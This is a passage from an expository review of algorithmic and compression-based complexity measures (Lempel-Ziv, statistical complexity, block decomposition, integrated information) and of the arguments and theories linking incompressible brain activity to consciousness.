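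| Pseudorandom generator | About 1 | None if the program and seed are known | A short program | Depends on how the program works |
| Rule 30 | About 1 | None if the rule and starting row are known | A short rule, run for many steps | Neighbouring cells affect one another |
| Encrypted copy of an orderly recording | About 1 | Low with the key, maximal without it | That of the original, but hidden | That of the original, but hidden |

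How unpredictable the generator, the automaton and the encrypted copy are depends on what the observer knows and can compute. *On the analysis of signals in a permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity* (2017) describes the 1976 Lempel-Ziv measure as Kolmogorov complexity restricted to programs that only copy and paste. Such programs cannot apply an XOR rule, so they have to store the rule's output almost in full.

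Order in brain activity is probably not this hard to detect. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, assumes that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no complicated mathematical constructions such as π. Compressed size would then be close to Kolmogorov complexity. Chaotic activity in the brain could violate this assumption. Even if it holds, the coin-tossing channels remain a problem, because their compressed size correctly reflects their Kolmogorov complexity even though they have neither structure nor integration.

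### Non-random strings with maximal Lempel-Ziv complexity

Estevez-Rams and colleagues constructed strings to have as many LZ76 words as possible by keeping each word as short as it can be. These strings score higher than random ones because a random string sometimes repeats a long earlier stretch by chance, which makes a longer word and leaves fewer symbols for other words. At 100,000 symbols, coin tosses had 88 per cent as many words as the constructed string. With the usual n/log₂ n normalisation, the coin tosses score 1.02 and the constructed string about 1.16.

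Zeros and ones are almost equally common in the constructed strings, so source entropy does not reveal how they were made, but the frequencies of longer patterns do. In a random string, each of the 64 possible six-symbol patterns makes up about 1.56 per cent of the total. In a constructed string of a million symbols, the shares ranged from 1.41 to 1.68 per cent, a much wider spread than in a random string of the same length.

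Short programs can compute the binary digits of π, √2 and the golden ratio, but above about 1,000 symbols the LZ76 counts of these digits were indistinguishable from those of random strings. Estevez-Rams and colleagues conclude that an intelligent agent could construct a string that appears random by LZ76 but not by Kolmogorov complexity. This is consistent with the theorem that LZ76 converges on the entropy rate, because the theorem applies to stationary sources and infinitely long strings.

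### Definitions of structure

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed statistical complexity in 1989. They treat two histories of a source as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group of equivalent histories is a causal state, and the statistical complexity is the entropy of these states:

C = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)),

where p(s) is the share of time the source spends in state s. A coin's history makes no difference to its future, so a coin has one causal state and a complexity of 0. An alternating string has two states and a complexity of 1 bit. A two-state chain that switches one time in ten also has a complexity of 1 bit, because only its last symbol matters and both symbols are equally common. The value stays at 1 bit if the chain switches four times in ten, but drops to 0 if it switches exactly half the time. A small error in estimating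 the probabilities can therefore change the result by a whole bit.

Statistical complexity also needs a lot of data, because the researcher has to estimate what follows each possible history. Eight binary channels have 256 possible columns and almost 17 million possible histories of three time steps. Ten seconds of EEG at 250 samples per second contain only 2,500 time steps.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity, from 1996, separates regular information from random information. It describes a string as a typical member of an ensemble E, a collection of possible strings with a probability for each. The full description takes K(E) + H(E) bits, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities and H(E) is the ensemble's entropy. The effective complexity is the smallest K(E) among the ensembles that bring this total close to its minimum. It is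 low for both random and constant strings, because a short program can describe the ensemble of all strings of a given length, to which a random string belongs, as well as an ensemble whose only member is a constant string.

A related measure, sophistication, uses a set S instead of an ensemble. Aaronson and colleagues define it as the smallest K(S) for which S contains x and

K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

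where |S| is the number of strings in the set and c is a small tolerance. No algorithm can compute either measure in general. They are also harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity, for which any shorter program gives a better upper bound. For sophistication, a researcher has to search for the best set and the best description of x within that set at the same time.

Even an exact value for sophistication might be of little use. Aaronson and colleagues show that if a short program with random steps produces a string, the string's sophistication is almost certainly low. This is because the set of outputs as likely as that string is easy to describe, and the string is a typical member of it. If a short stochastic model could generate an EEG, the recording would almost certainly have low sophistication too, however intricate it looked.

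Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures complexity by running time instead of program length. It is the running time of the fastest program that outputs the string and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Random and constant strings are both shallow, because a program can print either quickly. A string is deep if every near-shortest program for it takes a long time to run. Logical depth is uncomputable, and Aaronson and colleagues know of no efficient way to approximate it. They also object that simple programs can produce visually complex patterns quickly.

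Light-cone complexity measures how much information a system's past and future share. For each point, it takes the mutual information (the number of bits shared) between everything that could have influenced the point and everything the point could influence. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of time steps included, and its developers used only one. Slow change can inflate the measure. For example, if a completely mixed liquid changes by one particle per step, the measure stays high because the liquid's past and future share nearly all their random detail. A slow or heavily oversampled brain signal could cause the same problem.

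### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure of structure that they could compute, so they used apparent complexity, the compressed size of data after smoothing removes random detail. They tested it on a simulation of cream mixing into coffee, using a square grid with 1 for cream and 0 for coffee. The cream starts in the top half. In the interacting version, each step swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee cells. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves at random at each step, and several can share a cell.

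The researchers used gzip to compress two versions of each state. They estimated the state's entropy from the compressed size of the original grid. To estimate apparent complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream), and used the compressed size of the result.

The compressed size of the original grid rose as the liquids mixed, because a random arrangement of cells contains little repetition. The compressed size of the smoothed grid rose and then fell. The smoothed grid starts as two plain areas with a narrow border. Halfway through, it contains irregular patches of different levels. Once the liquids have mixed, it is almost uniform because nearly every average is close to one-half. The maximum compressed size grew with the number of cells for the original grid, but only with the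 length of a side for the smoothed grid.

Part of the rise was an artefact of using three levels. If the averages change smoothly from top to bottom, some rows lie at the boundary between two levels. Tiny fluctuations then push each cell in those rows to one level or the other, and gzip has to store the resulting random pattern. The researchers corrected this by using seven levels and replacing any cell within one level of its row's most common value with that value. This flattened the curve to a low value in the non-interacting version, but complexity still rose and fell in the interacting version.

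The flattened curve is consistent with a proof for the non-interacting version, where the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. The particles move independently, so averages over large squares almost always stay near their expected values. A program can calculate the whole smoothed picture from the grid size n and the time t, so describing the picture takes only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant.

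The peak in the interacting version is less certain. Aaronson and colleagues had only numerical evidence for it, and the size of a gzip file gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. The swapping rule also closely resembles the symmetric exclusion process, in which the expected density spreads by ordinary diffusion and two cells are never more likely to be occupied together than by chance. Averages over large squares should therefore stay near their expected values here too, so the remaining peak may also be partly an artefact.

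Researchers could apply the same method to an activity matrix, which would take one extra compression. Smoothing would turn independent coin tosses into an almost uniform picture with low apparent complexity. But it also removes fine-scale order, including the whole pattern of an alternating string, so the result depends on how much smoothing the researcher chooses. The boundary artefact could also occur in EEG when a signal stays close to its threshold.

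### The block decomposition method

Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, argue that popular compressors detect only statistical regularities and miss algorithmic ones, such as a short rule that generates irregular output. Their block decomposition method (BDM) looks for short programs instead of repetition. They ran billions of small Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape, and counted how often each short string came out. If D(s) is the share of halting machines that output the string s, its estimated complexity is

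CTM(s) = log₂(1/D(s)),

where CTM stands for coding theorem method. The coding theorem states that a string's Kolmogorov complexity equals the logarithm of one over its probability as the output of a random program, give or take a constant. Strings that many machines produce should therefore have short programs.

For longer data, the researchers cut the string or matrix into blocks b and add up

BDM = Σ [CTM(b) + log₂ n_b],

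where the sum includes each distinct block once and n_b is the number of times it occurs. Most of the cost comes before anyone analyses a recording. Running the 3.7 billion machines with four states took four hours, and running the 9.7 trillion with five states took 450 days. After that, a program only has to look up the blocks, such as strings of 12 symbols or squares of 4 by 4.

Zenil and colleagues give 001010110101 and 001101011010 as examples of strings that many small machines produce but that appear random when measured by entropy or popular compressors. These examples are mixed evidence against LZ76, because the first is fairly simple by that measure too. LZ76 splits the first string into four words (0, 01, 01011 and 0101) and the second into five. An alternating string of the same length has three words, and the first 12 symbols of Estevez-Rams's constructed string have six.

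BDM values are not literal program lengths either. In one example, an alternating string of 18 symbols has a value of 57.6 bits, more than three times the string's length. Part of the excess comes from overlapping blocks, which count most symbols several times. Without overlap, the order of the blocks doesn't affect the value. Suppose a recording contains a million blocks of 12 coin tosses. There are only 4,096 possible blocks, so if each has a CTM value of about 30 bits, the total is roughly 155,000 bits. The true Kolmogorov complexity is close to 12 million bits, because the order of the blocks is also random. A good pseudorandom string contains the same blocks about equally often, so its BDM value is about the same as that of coin tosses.

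Vitányi objects that the constant in the coding theorem is probably well above 100 bits, while the strings in question have complexities below about 20, so the error the constant allows could be larger than the values the method estimates. Zenil replies in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) that the method was designed for short strings, which other methods could not handle, and that its values agree with the size of the smallest machine found to produce each string. This agreement shows that the method is consistent for a particular family of machines, but not that the constant is small for others. Zenil and colleagues do report, however, that different families give correlated results.

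BDM has had some success on small binary matrices. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, trained networks with binary weights to recognise handwritten digits. In a medium-sized network, the BDM of the weights correlated with the training error at about 0.91, compared with about 0.72 for the entropy of the same blocks. In the largest network, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.86, and entropy did slightly better on random data. Sakabe and colleagues did not compare BDM with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, so their results do not show that BDM detects anything a compressor would miss. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) extends the method so that related blocks can share part of their description. It proves that finding the best way to share is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every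 case.

### Measures of integration

To measure integration, researchers have to compare the parts of a system with the whole. The simplest comparison is total correlation, the sum of the channels' separate entropies minus the entropy of all of them together:

I = Σ H(channel) − H(all channels).

Total correlation is highest when all channels are identical, so it does not require any specialisation. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's neural complexity was meant to require both. It starts from the mutual information between a group of channels A and the remaining channels B, which is H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B). For N channels,

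neural complexity = Σ (average mutual information over all groups of k channels),

where k runs from 1 to N/2.

Four systems of eight binary channels show how the measures differ. In the last one, four channels output random coin tosses. Each of the other four depends on a different set of three of those channels and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| System | Lempel-Ziv score | Total correlation (bits) | Neural complexity (bits) | Mutual information across the weakest division (bits) |
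|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent coins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight identical channels | 0.13 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Four identical pairs | 0.5 | 4 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Four coins and four combinations | 0.5 | 4 | 9.6 | 1 |

The Lempel-Ziv scores are the limits approached as recordings get longer. The four pairs and the four combinations get the same score, even though separating the pairs from each other wouldn't change their activity. Neural complexity is higher for the combinations, but it is still high for the pairs because it averages over all divisions of the system. Only the value for the weakest division shows that the pairs are unconnected.

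Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi developed later, identifies consciousness with integrated information. Calculating its measure, Φ, also involves finding the division that makes the least difference, but the comparison uses causes and effects within the system instead of simple correlations. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018), in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, explain that the search covers every way of dividing the system into parts. There are about 4.2 million ways to divide 12 channels and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ to divide 25. They describe a version that works for a brain model of 998 nodes, but it assumes linear dynamics and uses a different division.

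Calculating neural complexity requires dividing the system in fewer ways, but it still requires a joint probability for every state the system can be in, and 25 binary channels have 33 million possible states. Researchers can avoid estimating these probabilities by assuming the signals are Gaussian, because the entropies then depend only on the signals' variances and correlations.

### Building integration into a compression measure

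Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, tried to combine the low cost of compression with the aims of IIT. Their measure, Φᶜ, tests how far a disturbance of one node spreads through a network:

1. Feed a random binary string of 200 symbols into one node and record the output of every other node.
2. Repeat this with a constant string.
3. For each of the other nodes, subtract the complexity of its output in the constant condition from its complexity in the random condition.
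4. Add up these differences.
5. Do the same for every node in the network and keep the largest total.

Complexity can be measured with normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity or with effort-to-compress (ETC), which counts the rounds of replacing common pairs of symbols needed to make a string constant. In a network of one OR gate, one AND gate and one XOR gate, disturbing the OR gate gave ETC differences of 0.241 and 0.307 in the other two gates. Their sum, 0.548, was larger than the totals from disturbing either of the other gates, so it was the network's Φᶜ.

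The number of disturbances equals the number of nodes, so the amount of computation grows slowly with network size. Φᶜ hardly depended on the network's starting state, whereas Φ for the same three gates ranged from 0.25 to 1.92. The two measures ranked three-node networks similarly, but their rankings matched less closely for networks of four and five nodes.

The sizes of the differences in Φ and Φᶜ matched less well. Replacing the AND gate with an XOR gate in a network of two ORs, an AND and an XOR raised average Φ from 0.33 to 2.08, more than sixfold. The same change raised Φᶜ by only 10 per cent with Lempel-Ziv complexity and 1 per cent with ETC. Virmani and Nagaraj acknowledge this poor resolution and suggest it may arise because they tested only fully connected networks, in which disturbances reach every node.

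A more serious problem appears in a network with fewer connections. Suppose one node broadcasts its input to four others, which copy it and send nothing back. The four receiving nodes have a complexity of about 1 when the input is random and near 0 when it is constant. Φᶜ is therefore about 4, which Virmani and Nagaraj give as the theoretical maximum for five nodes. Under IIT, this network has a Φ of 0 because information flows in only one direction. Virmani and Nagaraj did not test this kind of network, but they propose the measure for brains and other networks with varied connections.

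Φᶜ does not measure integration because it scores each node separately and adds the scores. Four copies of one signal get the same total as four different signals of equal complexity, so Φᶜ doesn't capture the dependence between nodes or the variety of their joint states. It measures how far variation spreads across the network. Integration requires that spread, but broadcasting one signal to every node also produces it.

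A compressor can estimate dependence if it processes the channels both separately and together. Aaronson and colleagues suggest a similar calculation with gzip for light-cone complexity. Applied to total correlation, it gives

Σ C(channel) − C(all channels),

where C is the compressed size in bits. On a long recording, this would approach 7 bits per time step for the eight identical channels and 4 for both the pairs and the combinations. It would still not distinguish a unified system from separate pairs unless the researcher also compared different divisions. At realistic lengths it could miss dependence that involves many channels, since a compressor needs long stretches to repeat before it can benefit from an XOR rule.

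Shared noise also raises this value. If an EEG's reference electrode picks up interference, the same fluctuations appear in every channel, even if the brain areas beneath them do not interact. Stimulating one area and recording the response elsewhere reduces this problem, because the experimenter knows where and when the stimulation began.

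## The argument linking consciousness to incompressible activity

The theoretical case for using compression as an index of consciousness starts from Tononi and Edelman's observation that each experience is unified and differs from a vast number of others. The argument has four premises, and the fourth is also its conclusion:

1. Each experience is one of very many possible experiences.
2. A system that supports many experiences must enter many distinct physical states.
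3. Over a short recording, this variety appears as activity that is hard to compress.
4. Compressed size therefore tracks consciousness.

*Is Consciousness Computable?* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the first premise with a thought experiment adapted from Tononi. A candle factory buys a detector that can distinguish the smell of chocolate from the smell of lavender. When it flashes "chocolate", it rules out one alternative, so the response carries 1 bit of information. People can distinguish more than 10,000 smells, so a person who recognises chocolate rules out thousands of alternatives, and the response carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. On this view, an experience is informative because it rules out all the other experiences the person could have had.

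Premise 2 assumes that two different experiences need two different brain states, and premise 3 assumes that those differences appear in the recorded activity.

### Where the argument needs integration

Premise 2 also requires that the states belong to one integrated system. In the second half of the thought experiment, the factory upgrades to a detector that distinguishes a million smells. The detector generates 19.9 bits per smell, more than a human nose. But it looks up each smell separately, so its response to chocolate would be the same if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries. A million simple detectors in the same room would do the same job. Tononi concludes that such a device has no experience of chocolate, because its large repertoire of states does not belong to any single entity.

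Premise 3 also holds for unconnected parts, so a compression score does not show whether the parts are integrated, as premise 2 requires, and premise 4 has to reintroduce this condition. Schartner and colleagues describe the choice of simpler measures as pragmatic. Earlier measures of how much information brain areas share were closer to the theory, but they assumed stationary and linear signals, which limits what researchers can conclude from real recordings. Researchers who apply compression to human brain activity usually assume that the brain is integrated. This is reasonable for a healthy waking brain, but less safe under anaesthesia or after an injury, when brain areas may stop communicating.

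### Necessary, sufficient or only correlated

Premises 2 and 3 describe what must happen in a conscious system. At most, they imply that incompressible activity is necessary for consciousness. A low score would then be evidence against consciousness, but a high score would not settle whether the system is conscious.

A high score is not sufficient for consciousness, because white noise is incompressible but not conscious. Complicated brain tissue isn't sufficient either. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex and appears just as complicated, yet does not give rise to consciousness. This doesn't show how compressible cerebellar activity is, but it is a reason not to infer consciousness from complexity alone.

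Many researchers claim only a correlation. Scott and Carhart-Harris call complexity an "explanatory correlate", a property that accompanies the neural processes behind awareness but need not cause awareness. They say that an increase in brain complexity without an increase in awareness would refute the link. They propose testing this by giving psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms, to sedated volunteers and later to patients with disorders of consciousness. The volunteers would make the better test, because if complexity rose in an unresponsive patient whose behaviour stayed the same, either the patient might have become more aware without being able to show it, or the link might be false.

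The Ethics Blog (2021) divides the justifications for linking complexity to consciousness into bottom-up and top-down. A bottom-up justification starts from data on people who are clearly conscious. Such data can support a correlation in those people, but don't show whether it extends to infants, other animals or machines. A top-down justification starts from the character of experience and infers what the brain must be like. But a property of an experience need not be a property of the process that produces it. Seeing something red doesn't require red neurons, so a varied experience might not require equally varied activity.

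### The entropic brain hypothesis and contentless experience

The entropic brain hypothesis extends premise 4 from whether consciousness is present to how rich it is. In *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reasoning in four steps. First, experience has informational content. Seeing that a coin has landed heads up, for example, has at least one bit. Second, richer experiences have more of this content. Third, the brain's information processing correlates with this content. Fourth, richer experiences should therefore come with higher entropy in the brain's activity. The hypothesis applies only between a lower and an upper limit, outside which entropy no longer correlates with consciousness.

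Some kinds of meditation seem to contradict the hypothesis. In a minimal phenomenal experience, a person is awake and aware but has few or no thoughts, sensations or objects in mind. One example is jhāna, a state of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation, and the drug 5-MeO-DMT may produce something similar. The hypothesis predicts low entropy in these states, but Mago and colleagues cite several recent studies in which meditators had high signal diversity, along with tentative evidence of the same for 5-MeO-DMT. LSD and psilocybin also raise entropy, although people describe those experiences as full of content.

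These cases need not contradict premise 1. An experience of nothing in particular could rule out as many alternatives as any other experience, just as a blank page is one of the many pages a printer can print. The meditators do cast doubt on the step from experience to activity. If someone has nearly the same simple experience for several minutes, the premises give no reason to expect unusually varied activity during that time.

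Mago and colleagues, who include Carhart-Harris, respond by linking richness to a different quantity. They assume that the brain constantly updates its beliefs about the causes of its sensory input. The prior is what it believes before taking in new evidence, and the posterior is what it believes afterwards. They define complexity as the distance between the two:

complexity = Σ q log₂(q/p),

where p is the prior probability of each possibility and q is its posterior probability. Complexity is zero if the evidence changes nothing, and high if the evidence greatly revises what the brain believed.

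According to the hypothesis, psychedelics and absorbed meditation both make high-level priors less precise, which raises entropy. Under LSD, sensory evidence keeps its influence, so the loosened model fits even small fluctuations as if they were meaningful, like an overfitted statistical model, and much more content forms. In jhāna, sensory evidence loses its influence too, so beliefs stay vague and little content forms.

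A small calculation shows that the two quantities can separate in this way. Suppose that a brain estimates one quantity, such as the brightness of a light. Its prior and its evidence are both bell curves, and the evidence is centred one unit away from the expected value. The variances are invented for illustration, and a larger variance means less precision:

| State | Variance of prior | Variance of evidence | Entropy of posterior (bits) | Complexity (bits) |
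|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary waking | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| Psychedelic | 4 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.70 |
| Absorbed meditation | 4 | 16 | 2.89 | 0.02 |

Entropy is higher in both altered states than in ordinary waking, while complexity doubles in one and falls almost to zero in the other. But if the evidence is centred three units from the expected value instead of one, complexity falls slightly in the psychedelic state, from 1.76 to 1.62 bits, because a vague prior is easier to reconcile with surprising input.

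The larger difficulty is that these are entropies of beliefs, while a compressor measures the variety of recorded voltages. Mago and colleagues acknowledge this but argue from the physics of information that the two are closely related. They do not measure anyone's prior and posterior beliefs, so their explanation of the meditation results remains a conjecture.

Mago and colleagues' view may also be too flexible. In one experienced practitioner of Mahāmudrā, a Tibetan Buddhist tradition, Lempel-Ziv complexity fell during nondual awareness, a state in which the division between self and world fades. They consider this consistent with their view because a very simple model of the world should have both low complexity and low entropy. But in jhāna, they pair low complexity with high entropy. Unless researchers can predict which pairing a state will produce, either result will seem to fit the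 view.

The researchers also suggest that states of consciousness need a third dimension besides entropy and richness, because anaesthesia and jhāna both have little content but differ in entropy. Candidates include wakefulness and the brain's responsiveness to a pulse, which PCI measures. No one had yet measured PCI in jhāna, and a low value would be a problem for the proposal that responsiveness is the third dimension.

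### Possible states and visited states

Premise 2 uses "many states" to mean both the states a system could enter, which make up its repertoire, and the states it enters during a recording. Ten seconds of Schartner and colleagues' 25-channel EEG, for example, contain at most 2,500 of the 33.5 million possible columns.

A short recording therefore gives a poor estimate of the size of a repertoire. Suppose one system moves at random among all 33.5 million columns, while another is limited to 65,536 of them, picked at random. In ten seconds, the first would enter about 2,500 different columns and the second about 2,450. The two recordings would be almost equally hard to compress, although the first system's repertoire is 512 times as large.

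Integrated information theory concerns a system's repertoire of possible states. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* describes the theory as an algorithm that takes a model of a physical system, including its current state and the laws by which it changes, and returns which parts are conscious, what they are conscious of, and how conscious they are. The laws matter because they specify what the system would do from states it is not in. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, likewise treat an experience as specific because of how it differs from its alternatives, which don't have to occur.

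A quiet system could therefore be conscious and still have a low score. If a brain stayed in one state for ten seconds, with most of its neurons silent but able to fire, its recording would be almost constant and would compress to almost nothing. But its connections would be intact, so by the theory's calculation it could have high integrated information. The role of such silent units is still under discussion, and is one of three main issues in *Beyond accommodation*, a commentary on functionalist theories of consciousness.

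One reply is to test the repertoire by disturbing the system, much as pressing a few keys distinguishes a working piano from a broken one when both are silent. PCI works in a similar way. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* describes the index as a rough measure of the brain's potential for differentiation and integration, and therefore of its current capacity for consciousness. In that experiment, ketamine raised the diversity of spontaneous activity but not the complexity of the response to a pulse, so the two approaches can disagree. PCI also tests only part of the repertoire, since one pulse at one place produces one kind of response.

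Sarasso and colleagues give a more practical answer, judging an index by its sensitivity and specificity, the shares of conscious and unconscious cases it classifies correctly. They find it remarkable that complexity is consistently higher when consciousness is present, even in difficult cases such as dreaming. If conscious human brains are hardly ever quiet, the exception makes little difference in a hospital. However, this kind of validation would probably miss a quiet conscious state, because researchers can check an index only against people who respond or later remember an experience, and someone whose brain is nearly silent might do neither.

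### The wrong scale, or variety that changes nothing

Premise 3 assumes that the recording captures the states that matter for experience. Oizumi and colleagues hold that each experience has definite borders and a particular grain in space and time. An EEG electrode has its own grain, because it sums the activity of a very large number of neurons. If one group of neurons beneath it is active whenever another is silent, and the reverse, the sum stays constant and the electrode does not register the change.

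The recording can also be too fine-grained. If the relevant brain states last a tenth of a second, an EEG sampled 250 times per second takes 25 samples of each. Much of the score then reflects fluctuations within a state, which may make no difference to experience. Similarly, the fully mixed liquid in the coffee automaton was hard to compress cell by cell but almost uniform after smoothing.

Even at the right scale, the variety may carry no information for the system itself. Oizumi and colleagues define intrinsic information as "differences that make a difference" within a system. Suppose a researcher replays a recording of a waking person's brain activity on a grid of lamps, one per channel. The lamps produce the same activity matrix and therefore the same score, but no lamp affects any other. An outside observer can extract as much information from the lamps as from the brain, but that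 information makes no difference within the grid. A compressor receives only the matrix, so no refinement of the algorithm could distinguish the lamps from the brain. A researcher would have to intervene, for example by switching off one lamp to see whether the others change.

### Levels of consciousness on a single line

A compression score ranks all recordings on a single scale. Premise 4 therefore works best if states of consciousness also fall on a single scale, which several researchers dispute. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) propose five dimensions for comparing species: perceptual richness, evaluative richness (how varied an animal's good and bad feelings are), integration at a time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. They reject any single ranking of animals as more or less conscious because a species can be high on one dimension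 and low on another.

The same problem arises when comparing human states. High complexity tends to accompany rich sensory experience and few constraints on attention, which make it harder to pursue a goal or respond to events. Someone on a strong dose of LSD may score higher than someone doing mental arithmetic and still be much worse at following instructions. Calling the person on LSD more conscious requires deciding that sensory richness counts for more than control, and compression scores provide no basis for that decision.

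The choice matters for Scott and Carhart-Harris's proposal. If psilocybin raised a patient's score, the patient might be having richer experiences without being better able to understand questions or communicate. They argue that richness is the right target, and they know of no evidence that amphetamine or other stimulants, which mainly increase arousal, raise complexity. They suggest comparing psilocybin directly with stimulants. But the meditation results also count against treating the score as a measure of richness, since jhāna combines high diversity with very little content.

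Scott and Carhart-Harris are sympathetic to the multidimensional view but find its details underspecified, and they see practical value in simple guiding principles. A single score can work well when the dimensions change together, as in deep dreamless sleep, when perception, self-awareness and control all decline. The choice of which dimension the score tracks matters much more when some increase and others decrease, as they can under psychedelics. Koculak and Wierzchoń (2022), in *How much consciousness is there in complexity?*, note that researchers have successfully used complexity to distinguish states of consciousness but have done little work on how it relates to the content of experience. They call for experiments that vary what people experience and test whether complexity changes too.

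### Ruffini's algorithmic theory

Some theories tie consciousness to compression that the brain performs, rather than to the compressibility of its activity. In *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness*, Ruffini (2017) assumes that consciousness exists and asks what gives experience its structure. He proposes that the brain builds compressive models, which are short descriptions that account for large amounts of sensory data, and that running these models structures experience. He named the approach Kolmogorov Theory, after Kolmogorov complexity.

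The theory applies to algorithmic agents, which *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent* (Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek, 2025) defines as information-processing systems that have goals, exchange signals with the world, infer and run compressive models, plan, and act. A modelling engine generates the data that the agent should be receiving. A comparator checks this against the data from the senses, and the errors show how well the model is doing.

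Their main example of a model is a function that turns a few parameters into a picture of a cat. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels of 8 bits each, or 80,000 bits, and 20 parameters of 8 bits each are enough to specify the cat's shape, position and colouring. An agent that has the function can describe each new cat in 160 bits, 500 times fewer than the raw picture. This is possible because the function captures regularities that cats share. In this sense, being able to compress the pictures is the same as having a model of cats.

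*The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* states the central hypothesis that an agent has structured experience to the extent that it has access to "encompassing, accurate, and compressive models". In *Kolmogorov Theory · Primer*, Ruffini divides the richness of experience into structure (how compressive the model is), breadth (how much of the agent's input and output it covers) and realism (how well its predictions match the data).

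The brain's compression of the world need not make its own activity easy to compress. Ruffini argues that a brain running such models to track data can produce activity that looks complex, with high entropy but a hierarchical organisation. As a scene changes, the activity that follows it changes too, and a Lempel-Ziv program has no access to the model that links the two. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

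K(activity) ≤ length of the model + length of its inputs + a constant.

This assumes that the model and its inputs completely determine the activity. If both are short, the activity has low Kolmogorov complexity even if its Lempel-Ziv score is high, as with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The idea also explains why Ruffini expected consciousness to go with high apparent entropy and low algorithmic complexity.

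A high Lempel-Ziv score is therefore compatible with the theory but weak evidence for it, since noise also scores high. A better test would compare the brain with the world it is modelling. Ruffini's suggested methods include mutual algorithmic information,

I(world : brain) = K(world) + K(brain) − K(world, brain),

which is high when a description of one shortens the description of the other. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) supports this approach with a theorem connecting successful regulation to shared algorithmic structure between a regulator and its world. Researchers could approximate the quantity by compressing a stimulus and a recording separately and together.

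Such a test would show that a system models its world, but perhaps not that it is conscious. Ruffini and colleagues count plants and suitably designed AI systems as agents. Ruffini writes in the primer that the central hypothesis is not a metaphysical claim about consciousness in general, but Ruffini and colleagues hypothesise that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, emerge when model-generated data successfully match data from the world. Dreams are difficult to reconcile with this stronger claim because they can be vivid when the senses supply very little data to match.

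### Maguire and colleagues' lossless integration

Maguire and colleagues also treat compression as something the brain does, but they use it to explain the unity of experience. They start from a problem with the XOR gate, the standard example of integrated information. Its output depends on both inputs, and neither input alone predicts it. But the gate turns two bits into one, so it loses half the information. If the brain stored experiences this way, each new memory would damage older ones. They therefore look for a kind of integration that loses no information.

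They think memories are like compressed data. Someone can change the first word of an ordinary text file without touching the rest, but in a highly compressed file no separate group of bits stands for that word, so changing it may require rebuilding the whole file. Similarly, a technician can delete two hours of video from a camera, but a surgeon couldn't remove yesterday from a person's memory, because yesterday's events have already influenced what the person remembers from today.

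Their first formula for this idea failed. It assigned a large amount of integration to simply writing two independent strings one after the other. They then defined integration by how hard an encoded experience is to edit. If m(z) is the brain's encoding of a stimulus z, the edit distance is

minimum over similar stimuli z′ of C(m(z) | m(z′)) / C(m(z)),

where C is Kolmogorov complexity and the vertical bar means "given". If the encoding of a similar stimulus makes m(z) easy to describe, the value is near 0, as it is for a digital camera. If it doesn't help at all, the value is 1.

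Maguire and colleagues then prove that no computable process can achieve complete lossless integration. Suppose that a computable process m could. Take a random string z and flip its first bit to get z′. Given m(z), a short program can try every possible string until it finds the one that encodes to m(z), then flip the first bit and encode the result to produce m(z′). This means m(z′) is easy to describe given m(z), which contradicts complete integration. They conclude that we must give up either the idea that consciousness is completely unified or the idea that a computer can model the brain. They also offer a milder reading, in which calling something conscious means that observers cannot break its behaviour down into independent parts.

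The proof depends on ignoring running time. For a 100-bit stimulus, the search could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, yet the program counts as a simple description because its text is short. A surgeon who had to search that way could never edit the memory in practice. A computable process could therefore be impossible for any real observer to take apart, so the stronger conclusion follows only if unity has to hold even against an observer with unlimited time.

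Incompressible data also isn't necessarily integrated. A string of coin tosses can hardly be compressed at all, but changing its first symbol leaves every other symbol intact. A compressed text file is hard to edit because the compressor mixes its contents, and a high compression score doesn't show whether such mixing has occurred.

Researchers would test Ruffini's theory by comparing brain activity with the world, and Maguire and colleagues' theory by comparing the brain's encodings of two similar stimuli, for example with the normalised compression distance. High integration would make the encodings very different even if the stimuli were almost the same. Random noise would make the encodings differ too, so researchers would also have to present the same stimulus twice and measure how much the responses differ by chance.

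## Evidence from spontaneous brain activity

Most studies of compression and consciousness record brain activity without stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse, then compare scores between states. Scores are usually lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and higher under psychedelics. It is much less certain that the scores track changes in a person's experience within a single state.

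### Propofol anaesthesia

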